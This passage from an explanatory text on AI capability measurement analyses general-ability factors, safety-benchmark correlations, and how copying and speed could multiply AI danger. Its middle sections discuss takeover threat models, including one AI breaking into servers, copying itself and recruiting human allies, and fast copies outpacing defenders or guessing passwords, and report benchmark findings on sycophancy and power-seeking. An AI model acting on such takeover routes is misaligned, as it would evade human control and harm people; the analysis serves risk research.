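The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the four standardised scores that varies most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the variation by choosing bigger weights. The weights w solve the equation Rw = λw for the largest λ, and λ is then the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the weighted sum. Every row of R adds up to 3.2, so four equal weights of 0.5 solve the equation with λ = 3.2. This is the largest λ, since the other solutions have λ = 0.4, 0.4 and 0. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4, and the first component accounts for 3.2/4, or 80 per cent, of it.

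This component only separates the two strong models from the two weak ones. R and S get the same score on it, 1.79, although R is 20 points better at mathematics and S is 20 points better on knowledge. The 80 per cent figure is therefore not a good reason to rank the models on one scale.

Factor analysis differs slightly from principal component analysis. It divides each test's variance into a part shared with the other tests and a part specific to that test, whereas principal component analysis uses all of the variance. Researchers have used both methods on language models, so the percentages below are only roughly comparable.

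### From leaderboards to the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in models listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and their test results. The journal version uses scores downloaded in March 2024. Many of the 3,862 models were near-copies of one another, and counting the same model many times would make any pattern look more certain than it is. So they removed redundant models with a clustering program, then dropped models that had similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). That left 591 models, with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

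All the correlations between tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and the general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected a general factor above four separate abilities, but their statistical model of this gave impossible results, including negative variances. A single factor fitted the data badly. They got an acceptable fit from a general factor plus a narrower one for reading and knowledge, with three further adjustments for pairs of tests that were especially alike. The general factor is strong, but they found the structure around it by exploring the data, so that structure needs confirming on other AI models.

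The high figures don't show that a language model has a more unified mind than a person, because the sample ranged from models with about 100 million parameters to models with more than 80 billion. If a psychologist tested five-year-olds and university students together, almost every skill would correlate strongly with every other, because the students would be better at nearly everything. Ilić and Gignac mention two other reasons for the high figures: some of the tests had thousands of questions, which reduces random error, and the set was narrower than a full human intelligence test, with nothing on visual reasoning, short-term memory or speed. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, since the models may have learned much of the material in training.

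Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar pattern in 77 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. On eight benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), the first principal component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance and the first three together for about 97 per cent. The first is roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming. Ruan and colleagues then related these components to the amount of computation used in training:

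$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log(C_m) + \nu_f$$

Here S is model m's score on a component, C is the computation its developer used to train it, and θ and ν are constants for the model's family f, such as the different sizes of Llama 2. Within a family, each tenfold increase in computation therefore adds about the same amount to S. For the first component, this straight line explained more than 90 per cent of the variation within each family. Families differ in how much ability they gain from a given amount of computation, but on this account they all gain the same few abilities.

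Both studies describe models from early 2024 or before. Laboratories have since added much more training on problems whose answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and coding. This could improve those skills more than others and weaken the general factor, so the studies' percentages may not hold for current models.

Later work at the research organisation Epoch AI starts from a single dimension and uses it to follow progress over several years. This is difficult because benchmarks go out of date: early models score almost nothing on the hard ones, and recent models get nearly full marks on the easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes how to "stitch" the results together by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark at the same time. Exam designers commonly use a formula like this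 one for the purpose:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

C is now the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and a is how sharply scores on b rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If a is 1, a model two points above the difficulty should score 88 per cent, and one five points above should score 99.3 per cent. A sixth point would add only 0.4 percentage points, which is why an easy test can't distinguish two strong models. A computer searches for the values of a, C and D that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, provided that enough other models' scores link those tests.

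The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale of this kind. Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 of March 2023 a score of 126 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162. The scale has no natural zero, so these scores do not show that Claude Fable 5 is 29 per cent more capable. Small gaps also mean little, because the uncertainty ranges overlap. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, with a range of about 159 to 165, and the range for Claude Fable 5 is about 159 to 166. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that estimated capability rises steadily over time, even though the method uses no information about dates or computation.

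This is good evidence that models have improved across many benchmarks, but it isn't independent evidence of a general factor, because a method that allows each model only one capability number will produce that number even when abilities are quite separate. Such an average would hide the difference between R and S, just as the first component did. To see what the number leaves out, we have to compare each model's actual scores with the predicted ones.

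### Ten domains instead of one

The best-known attempt to describe the whole profile comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental skills. They chose the skills using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from factor analyses of human test scores. It puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues give ten broad abilities 10 points each:

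| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, but its scores are still very uneven. It gets full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as the name of someone mentioned to it yesterday. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* attributes most of the improvement over GPT-4 to image and audio support, better mathematics, and a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

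In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is from 2025, so we shouldn't treat it as an estimate for later models.

Speed is one of the ten domains, but it counts for much less here than in arguments about risk. The domain has ten one-point tests, including reading a passage quickly, responding to a signal and drawing circles with a mouse. Both models got their points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so a model that reads a thousand times faster than a person earns the same point as one that only just keeps up. The test can therefore identify systems that are slower than a person, but it doesn't measure how much more a very fast system could do.

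Adding up the ten scores is also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend reporting the whole profile, because a system could score 90 per cent and still have no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) varies the averaging rule instead, so that weak domains can count for more. One way to do this is with a power mean, where x is the score in each domain as a fraction of the maximum:

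$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering p to 0.5 cuts GPT-5's score from 57 to 49 per cent and GPT-4's from 27 to 15 per cent. As p approaches 0, both scores fall to zero, because each model scores zero in at least one domain. The right p, like the right weights, depends on what the score is for. A lack of memory would seriously handicap a system trying to run a company for a year, but it may hardly matter to someone who wants a model to write one piece of malicious software in an afternoon.

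Users can also work around a model's weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people loading long documents into the context window to make up for a model's lack of long-term memory, and connecting it to a search engine because it misremembers facts. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't count them as real breadth. That seems reasonable in a definition of intelligence, but a risk analyst has to count them, since a system that can look up what it needs may be as dangerous as one that remembers it.

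*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether answering prompts well is enough for a system to qualify. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not present their score as a measure of danger. They separately define an AI that could engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, one that could carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and one that could sustain itself indefinitely and defend its existence. They write that any of these could arrive before or after AGI. If they are right, a government that waited for a high AGI score before taking precautions could act too late.

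### Which safety measures rise with general ability?

Whether the general factor can serve as a warning sign depends on which dangerous properties rise with it. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued that researchers should try to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, since many changes affect both. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far tests of the two overlap. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

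They took scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, as in the worked example. It accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variance, and for 78.3 per cent in a separate analysis of 27 base models. They then compared each chat model's score on this component with its scores on a range of safety benchmarks, using Spearman's correlation, which is based only on how the models rank. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, so a positive correlation below means that more capable models tend to score as safer, and a negative one that they tend to score as less safe.

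| What the safety benchmark rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising ethical considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by an AI (TAP) | −0.43 |
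| Not seeking power in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.46 |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and hacking (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The last row matters most for this dispute. The WMDP benchmark tests knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and Ren and colleagues reversed its scores so that knowing less counted as safer. More capable models almost always knew more of this material, so general ability predicted this kind of danger very well in early 2024, when nearly all of these models were new. But the benchmark measures only knowledge, and a model that can answer questions about viruses might still be unable to help anyone make one.

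The results for behaviour are less consistent. More capable models were better at recognising ethical considerations but more inclined to repeat the user's own opinion. The training that turns a base model into an agreeable assistant does not seem to explain this, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation in base models (−0.66). A model can evidently recognise what is right without acting on it, as Häggström's defence of the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, had no clear relationship with ability. With only 26 models, a correlation has to be about 0.39 in size to pass the usual test for ruling out chance. The correlation for jailbreaks written by people falls short of that, and the one for TAP only just passes.

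A correlation also doesn't measure how much a property changes. If each model in the ranking were slightly more sycophantic than the one before, the correlation would be perfect, but the change might be too small to matter. This applies to the power-seeking result, because scores on the MACHIAVELLI games differed little between models.

How a property is measured can affect the result as much as which property is chosen. Ren and colleagues looked at *calibration*, which is whether a model that claims to be 70 per cent sure is right about 70 per cent of the time. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with one common measure, the Brier score, but only 0.20 with another, root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score rewards right answers as well as calibration, so a model can improve on it just by knowing more. Researchers who used only the Brier score would conclude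 that calibration rises with general ability, even though the correlation would largely be due to the score's dependence on accuracy.

Ruan and colleagues used simpler benchmarks and the results of much weaker models to predict GPT-4's results on tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. So the skills an agent needs seem to rise with general ability, especially in coding. This doesn't show whether a more capable model is more inclined to pursue goals that nobody gave it.

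### What a factor across models leaves out

A general factor describes differences between models, and it can appear even if no single faculty inside a model produces it. Rich schools often have better football teams, orchestras and science laboratories than poor ones. Success in these areas would be strongly correlated across schools because of money, not because footballers and violinists share an ability. Training computation may have a similar effect on language models. Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.965 between computation and general ability in base models, which helps explain why some laws use computation as a stand-in for capability. Scores may also be correlated because developers train their models on much of the same text, and some train on material that resembles the tests.

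The distinction matters when someone tries to change one ability and leave the rest alone. If hazardous knowledge and general ability come from one underlying faculty, a developer can't remove the knowledge without damaging general ability. If they rise together because developers add more of everything, it may be possible to separate them. WMDP is partly a test of methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. A correlation of −0.88 across models shows what usually happens as developers scale up, but not what would happen if they tried hard to stop hazardous knowledge from rising with general ability. To find that out, researchers have to change a model and measure all its abilities again.

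Factor analysis can also miss the largest weaknesses. It relies on differences between models' scores, so it can't use a test on which every model scores the same. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a study did the same, the researcher would have to drop that test. The remaining tests could still yield a strong general factor, even though every model shared a weakness that hardly any person has.

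None of these studies measures how many copies of a model are running or what the model has access to. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, a score describes a single model and stays the same however many copies there are. Access affects the score only through the design of the test, because the designer decides whether a model may use a search engine or run code.

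## Calculations of what copying and speed add to a given level of ability

The best-known calculation of how many copies of a model could run and how much they could do is in Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay. He uses it to support his claim that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by their numbers. He imagines an AI that can do more or less anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and leaves to other essays the question of why such AIs might want to attack us.

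### Karnofsky's sum

It takes far more computation to create a model than to run it. Karnofsky compares this to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop and costs each user very little to run. When training ends, the developer still has the machines, and they can run a huge number of copies. The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The number of copies that the training computation could run for a year is

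$$N = \frac{C}{r \times Y}$$

Here C is the computation used in training, r is the computation one copy needs per second, and Y is the number of seconds in a year, about 3.2 × 10⁷. Karnofsky takes C to be 10³⁰ FLOP and r to be 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so N, the number of copies that could run for a year, is about 300 million. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. He expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on each machine.

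N is measured in copy-years, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run 300 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, they could run more than a billion. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that compares estimates of this kind, gives 100 days as a common length for training.

Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the economy. Karnofsky chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036. His figure for the computation needed to run a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training is ten times what the report expected developers to have available in that year. He says the central estimates would give an even larger population, but at a later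 date. The method has the odd result that, for a given amount of computation per copy, an AI that takes more computation to train can be run in more copies once it is trained.

Karnofsky's training figure of 10³⁰ FLOP looked excessive in 2022. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply to him, calculates that a run of that size would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output. Later projections make the figure more plausible. *Counting AGIs* uses Epoch AI's forecasting program to project beyond 2030, where Epoch's own analysis stops, and gets a largest possible training run of 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2034 and 2.6 × 10³⁰ in 2036, with electricity supply as the main constraint.

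### Newer estimates

*Counting AGIs* sets out a similar calculation for GPT-4 by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which requires machines that can do about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A model does roughly two operations per parameter to produce one token (about three quarters of a word). Davidson estimated that GPT-4 had 500 billion parameters, so each token took about 10¹² FLOP and the same machines could produce 3 million tokens a second. He counted 10 tokens a second as one copy working at a human pace, which gives 300,000 copies.

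The size of the model turns out not to matter here. By a standard approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and running takes two. The parameters therefore cancel, leaving

$$\text{copies} = \frac{3D}{T \times v}$$

where D is the number of tokens in the training text, T is the length of the training in seconds and v is the number of tokens per second that counts as one worker. Davidson's assumptions imply about 10¹³ tokens of text, which gives 300,000 again. He expected the machines that trained GPT-5 to be able to run 3 million copies of it because he assumed that its developers would use ten times as much text. A larger model costs more to run, but its developers also need more machines to train it.

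Deciding what counts as one worker is harder. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

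Another common method is to divide the available computation by that of a human brain. If OpenAI could do 10²⁵ FLOP a day and a brain does 10¹⁵ a second, the company had the equivalent of only about 100,000 workers. The choice of method changes the answer by a factor of 800, from 100,000 to 80 million, even though the assumptions about hardware are nearly the same. Even the 7 million were equivalent to people only on tasks that GPT-5 could do, which did not include running a company's sales department.

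Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Repeating Karnofsky's calculation with that number, and keeping his figure for running a copy, gives about 160,000 copies for a year. But training runs and hardware are growing fast. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make. They concluded that two years' production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models, or billions of cheaper ones. They warn that delays in building data centres could slow this down.

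| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Copies of a human-level AI that one developer could run for a year, around 2036 | About 300 million |
| Davidson | Copies of GPT-4 writing 10 tokens a second on the machines that trained it | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's equivalent in human workers in 2025, on tasks that GPT-5 could do | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Li and Bye | Agents using today's best models, on two years' output of chips for all companies | Tens to hundreds of millions |

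These numbers count different things and go out of date quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold. If OpenAI grew at the same rate as the rest of the industry, its 7 million workers would have become 32 million a year later. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies is therefore plausible for the industry within a few years. His argument also requires those copies to be able to do everything a remote worker can do, which these figures don't measure.

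### How many copies the argument needs

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* agrees that human-level AIs might take over but doubts that they would need to number in the hundreds of millions, or that anyone could use so many. A manager at a trading firm who received a million new staff would need job descriptions, departments and several layers of supervisors before the staff did anything useful. Office workers are harder to manage in large numbers than drones watching over a city, because they have to do tasks in the right order and avoid undoing each other's work. New products also need factories, trials and regulatory approval. The essay concedes that research may divide into independent pieces more easily than most office work, and that more capable AIs could supervise the others.

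Karnofsky also describes a route to takeover that starts with one copy. If governments restricted human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers, a single AI that broke into a few servers could copy itself, recruit some human allies and have them rent more machines. It would face little competition for the hardware. In this scenario, the AI needs access and allies before it can build a large population, so the danger depends first on whether it can get them.

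*Counting AGIs* points out that the initial number of AIs matters most if AI stays at roughly human level for several years, for example because progress stalls, governments impose a pause or a war cuts off chip supplies. Then 100 million AIs as productive as typical American workers would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. If AIs instead improve themselves quickly, the initial number matters much less, because far more capable systems soon replace the original ones.

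Karnofsky's argument shows that the danger might begin with AIs at the human level, well before anything that Bostrom would call a superintelligence. The argument is sometimes presented as showing that intelligence doesn't matter, which goes too far. His AIs can do scientific research, trade in financial markets and keep a conspiracy secret, so copying multiplies a great deal of general ability.

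### Copying skills, teams and experience

Counting copies as extra employees leaves out things that software can do and a workforce cannot. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that people who ask how clever each AI will be overlook the advantages that AIs have as a group. A company that wants a thousand excellent engineers today has to find and train them, but it could copy one excellent AI engineer a thousand times, and each copy would have the same judgement and knowledge of the code. The company could also justify spending far more on training that AI than on training any person, because the cost would be spread across all the copies.

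Patel extends this to whole teams. If a small group works unusually well together, copies of it could take on a thousand projects at once. He also imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer. A central version would then absorb what the copies had learned. Patel says he is only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

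When developers train a model, they already combine what its copies learn. They give each of a thousand copies a different part of the text, and each copy calculates how to adjust its parameters, or weights. The developers average these adjustments and apply the result to every copy, so each one benefits from text it has not read. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has often cited this sharing of weights as an advantage of digital minds over biological ones. People have to put what they know into words, and others have to spend years learning it.

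Merging copies is harder once they have done different jobs, because averaging works best when the copies are nearly identical. For sharing what they learn, Patel suggests written summaries, exchanges of the models' internal representations, or direct changes to their weights. Written summaries are easy, but they lose much of what makes an experienced worker good. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies may refuse to share their data with an AI developer, and privacy rules may forbid it, so an AI that learns how one hospital works may have to learn again at the next.

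The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, thinks software could capture some of the knowledge that firms never write down. Zeiss, for example, makes mirrors for chip factories using many small tricks, spread among employees who don't always know they are using them. Smith suggests that a competitor could record its own workers with cameras and sensors, have an AI look for small improvements, and test them quickly. He says this would depend on processing huge amounts of data quickly, not on the AI being cleverer than a person. Still, a person or program would have to interpret the recordings, and a program would be of little use if it couldn't tell useful tricks from irrelevant habits.

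Patel also expects copies to work for the company's interests without the rivalries and private ambitions of human staff. Identical training may well give copies similar goals, but these can still conflict. Two copies that each want their own project to succeed will compete for the same budget. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* cites Kaj Sotala, who wrote an early list of the advantages of digital minds in 2012, as saying that designers would have to give AIs shared goals and remove their self-interest to get the most out of a group. It adds that humans evolved together for hundreds of thousands of years and still find it hard to trust each other's promises.

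### Millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), in which the machines that trained a model run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work separately or together. He asks what a national security adviser would think if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027.

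In an earlier essay, which *Counting AGIs* quotes, Amodei based the speed on how fast models could read a page (a couple of seconds) and write one (about 20 seconds). Larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and he thought the two effects had roughly cancelled out. But a model that writes pages quickly may still take a long time to finish a job, because it may need to write many pages of working first. Amodei's figures also vary. Later in the 2026 essay, he writes that AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than people, but that the imaginary country takes only ten actions for each of ours.

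We can't tell from his description how much of the danger comes from the number of copies and their speed, because he assumes every instance is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. To separate the contributions, we have to hold ability fixed and ask what more copies or more speed would achieve.

#### Working in parallel

If output grows as the square root of the number of workers, 100 copies produce 10 times as much as one, and Karnofsky's 300 million produce about 17,000 times as much. The square root is only an assumption, but something like it is plausible for research, where people duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results and spend time in meetings. Copies might communicate better than people do, which would raise their output, but they might also duplicate more work because they all have the same ideas.

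On this assumption, increasing the copies' speed adds more to their output than increasing their number by the same factor. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. If the copies never have to wait for anything, a million of them produce 1,000 times as much as one copy at human speed, and working 50 times as fast raises that to 50,000 times. With the same number of tokens per second, the company could run 50 million copies at human speed, but they would produce only about 7,000 times as much as one, or about a seventh of the faster group's output.

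Real figures are hard to interpret. The venture capitalist Tunguz, summarising OpenAI's data on its own research, reports that 40 times the spending on computation brought only three times the work-hours, less than the 6.3 times implied by the square-root assumption above. But higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more copies, since a company may spend the money on more expensive models or harder tasks. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours also needed intervention from human supervisors, whom OpenAI can't copy.

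Many harmful activities are not subject to this limit, because the work divides into separate jobs. A hundred copies trying to defraud a hundred different pensioners don't need to coordinate. If each copy succeeds as often as one working alone would, a hundred copies do a hundred times the damage.

#### Waiting for the rest of the world

Kelly's complaint about "thinkism" applies to speed as well, since thinking faster does not make an experiment finish or a regulator answer any sooner. If a share f of a project can't be accelerated and the rest goes s times faster, the whole project finishes

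$$\frac{1}{f + \frac{1-f}{s}}$$

times sooner. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Take a project of 100 days, of which 20 go on waiting for experiments and 80 on thinking. A scientist who thinks 50 times faster needs 1.6 days for the thinking but still waits 20 days, and finishes in 21.6 days, about 4.6 times sooner. Even an infinitely fast thinker would finish only 5 times sooner.

| Share that cannot be accelerated | 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 100 times faster |
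|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Extra copies and greater ability can both reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose the 20 days consist of ten experiments lasting two days each. If the experiments don't depend on each other and the laboratory has room, ten copies could run them all at once and finish the project in 3.6 days. If each experiment depends on the last, extra copies don't help. But a better scientist might choose the experiments so well that five were enough, and would then finish in 11.6 days, 8.6 times as fast as the original 100 days. Greater speed alone couldn't match this, because the ten experiments would still take 20 days.

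Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how much the time needed to learn from practice can vary. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't safely put a half-trained car on every road. A faster computer would not have shortened that time by much.

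#### Making the same mistakes

Taking a majority vote among copies of one model is likely to improve accuracy less than a vote among independent advisers, because the copies have the same training and tend to go wrong on the same questions. If 11 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time. With enough people, the majority will almost always be right.

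Imagine that on half of all questions the copies think alike and give one shared answer, which is right 70 per cent of the time. On the other half they answer as independently as people would. The majority of 11 copies is then right about 81 per cent of the time:

$$0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.92 = 0.81$$

A million copies would raise this only to 85 per cent, because on some questions the copies all tend to give the same answer, and more votes don't change the result. Asking one model from each of several developers might help more, if the developers trained their models differently enough.

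Shared errors limit what copies can achieve but may also make them more dangerous. A thousand employees of a company tend to make different mistakes, so when one makes a bad decision, another usually objects. If a thousand copies all misread the same instruction, none of them will object. Shared errors also help defenders somewhat, since a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

### Does speed matter?

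Narayanan and Kapoor accept that human slowness explains why machines beat us so badly at chess. But they call human speed limits "irrelevant in most areas", because most tasks don't require long chains of rapid calculation or very quick reactions. When a task does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the whole.

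The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch uses slow-motion video to suggest the opposite. People filmed on a station platform hardly move, so the viewer has time to study each face and think about what that person will do next. A machine that thinks much faster than we do would be in the viewer's position. At 50 times human speed, it would have the equivalent of more than eight hours to plan while a person took a ten-minute coffee break. In a negotiation, it could prepare for every reply before the other person had finished speaking.

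The video makes a large speed ratio vivid, but it leaves out that a fast thinker who needs the person on the platform to sign a form still has to wait for the signature. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about many tasks, including most of those in a hospital or a ministry.

Arguments that outside delays would limit a fast AI are much less convincing about conflict. Diagnosing a patient in a second instead of ten minutes makes little difference if the patient then waits a week for treatment. But if an intruder gets into a company's network and the security staff need an hour to respond, an intruder working 50 times as fast as a person can do 50 hours' worth of human work in that time. The intruder doesn't need anyone's approval and mostly waits for other software. Amodei mentions software as well as the physical world among the things that might slow a fast AI, but software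 usually responds much faster than people who have to approve a decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention another case in their essay, the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices fell suddenly, probably in part because of high-speed automated trading. Exchanges responded with new circuit breakers. This supports their view that people can control fast systems with simple, fast tools, but it also shows that people sometimes build those tools only after an accident. A circuit breaker works because someone knows in advance what to measure and when to stop trading, and it is harder to write such a rule for an opponent that can choose its own method.

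### When number and speed can replace ability

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A copy that guesses a password or finds a flaw in a program knows at once that it has succeeded. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and more than 99 per cent after 5,000. A fast copy can make the attempts one after another, and many slower copies can make them at once. For a problem like this, a system that is usually wrong can be as dangerous as one that is usually right, if someone can run it enough times.

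Ability still affects p, sometimes enormously. If the chance of success is one in a billion, 7 million attempts will almost certainly all fail, and even 300 million will produce a success only about a quarter of the time. If a better model raises the chance to one in a million, 7 million attempts will almost certainly produce at least one success. But if every copy lacks the same necessary idea, p is zero and the number of copies makes no difference. For example, people who have never heard of germs could try thousands of remedies for cholera and keep drinking from the infected well.

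Noah Smith reports in Noahpinion that an AI model has disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Generations of mathematicians had worked on it, so adding more people of the same kind had not been enough. Smith takes such results as evidence that machines are now smarter than we are. He may be right, but the model could also have found the counterexample by trying an enormous number of possibilities, since counterexamples are often easier to check than to find. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to give a weaker model the same amount of computation and see whether it also found a counterexample.

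The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Smith quotes, thinks that human intelligence may already be fairly close to the best possible. He expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, but says that people can mostly get these by using computers. Smith answers that people who work together have to put everything they notice into words, so they lose patterns that are too complicated to explain. If he is right, one mind holding all the data could solve some problems that a large team could not. Copies of an AI would face the same difficulty if each could hold only part of the problem and had to describe it to the others.

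Extra copies also help much less when failures have consequences. A bank may block an account after three wrong passwords, so a model that guesses correctly once in a thousand times will almost certainly fail to get into a given account, however many copies it has. With 100,000 accounts, the same model could make three guesses at each and get into about 300 of them. A defender with one valuable target therefore has most to fear from a more capable attacker, while a company with 100,000 ordinary customers may lose as much to a mediocre attacker with enough copies as to a more capable one.

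## Experiments on persuasion

An attacker who can't guess a customer's password may still persuade the customer to reveal it. Persuasion is also the easiest of the disputed properties to test, because researchers can have an AI system talk to volunteers and measure whether the volunteers change their minds.

In a typical experiment, participants rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree with a statement, such as that the UK should raise the state pension age. A computer then randomly assigns each of them either to talk with a persuader or to join a control group, whose members chat about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the effect is

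$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{persuader}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

where each Ȳ is a group's average rating at the end. If the people who met the persuader average 58 and the control group averages 48, the effect is 10 percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance, and the control group reveals how far ratings drift without any persuasion. A 10-point effect doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of them by 50. To find out whether the change lasts, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

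### What makes an AI system persuasive

If models become more persuasive only as they become more capable in general, tests of general ability will also indicate growing persuasiveness. But if developers can train persuasion separately, a model with modest test scores could be unusually persuasive. The main evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), whose paper *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

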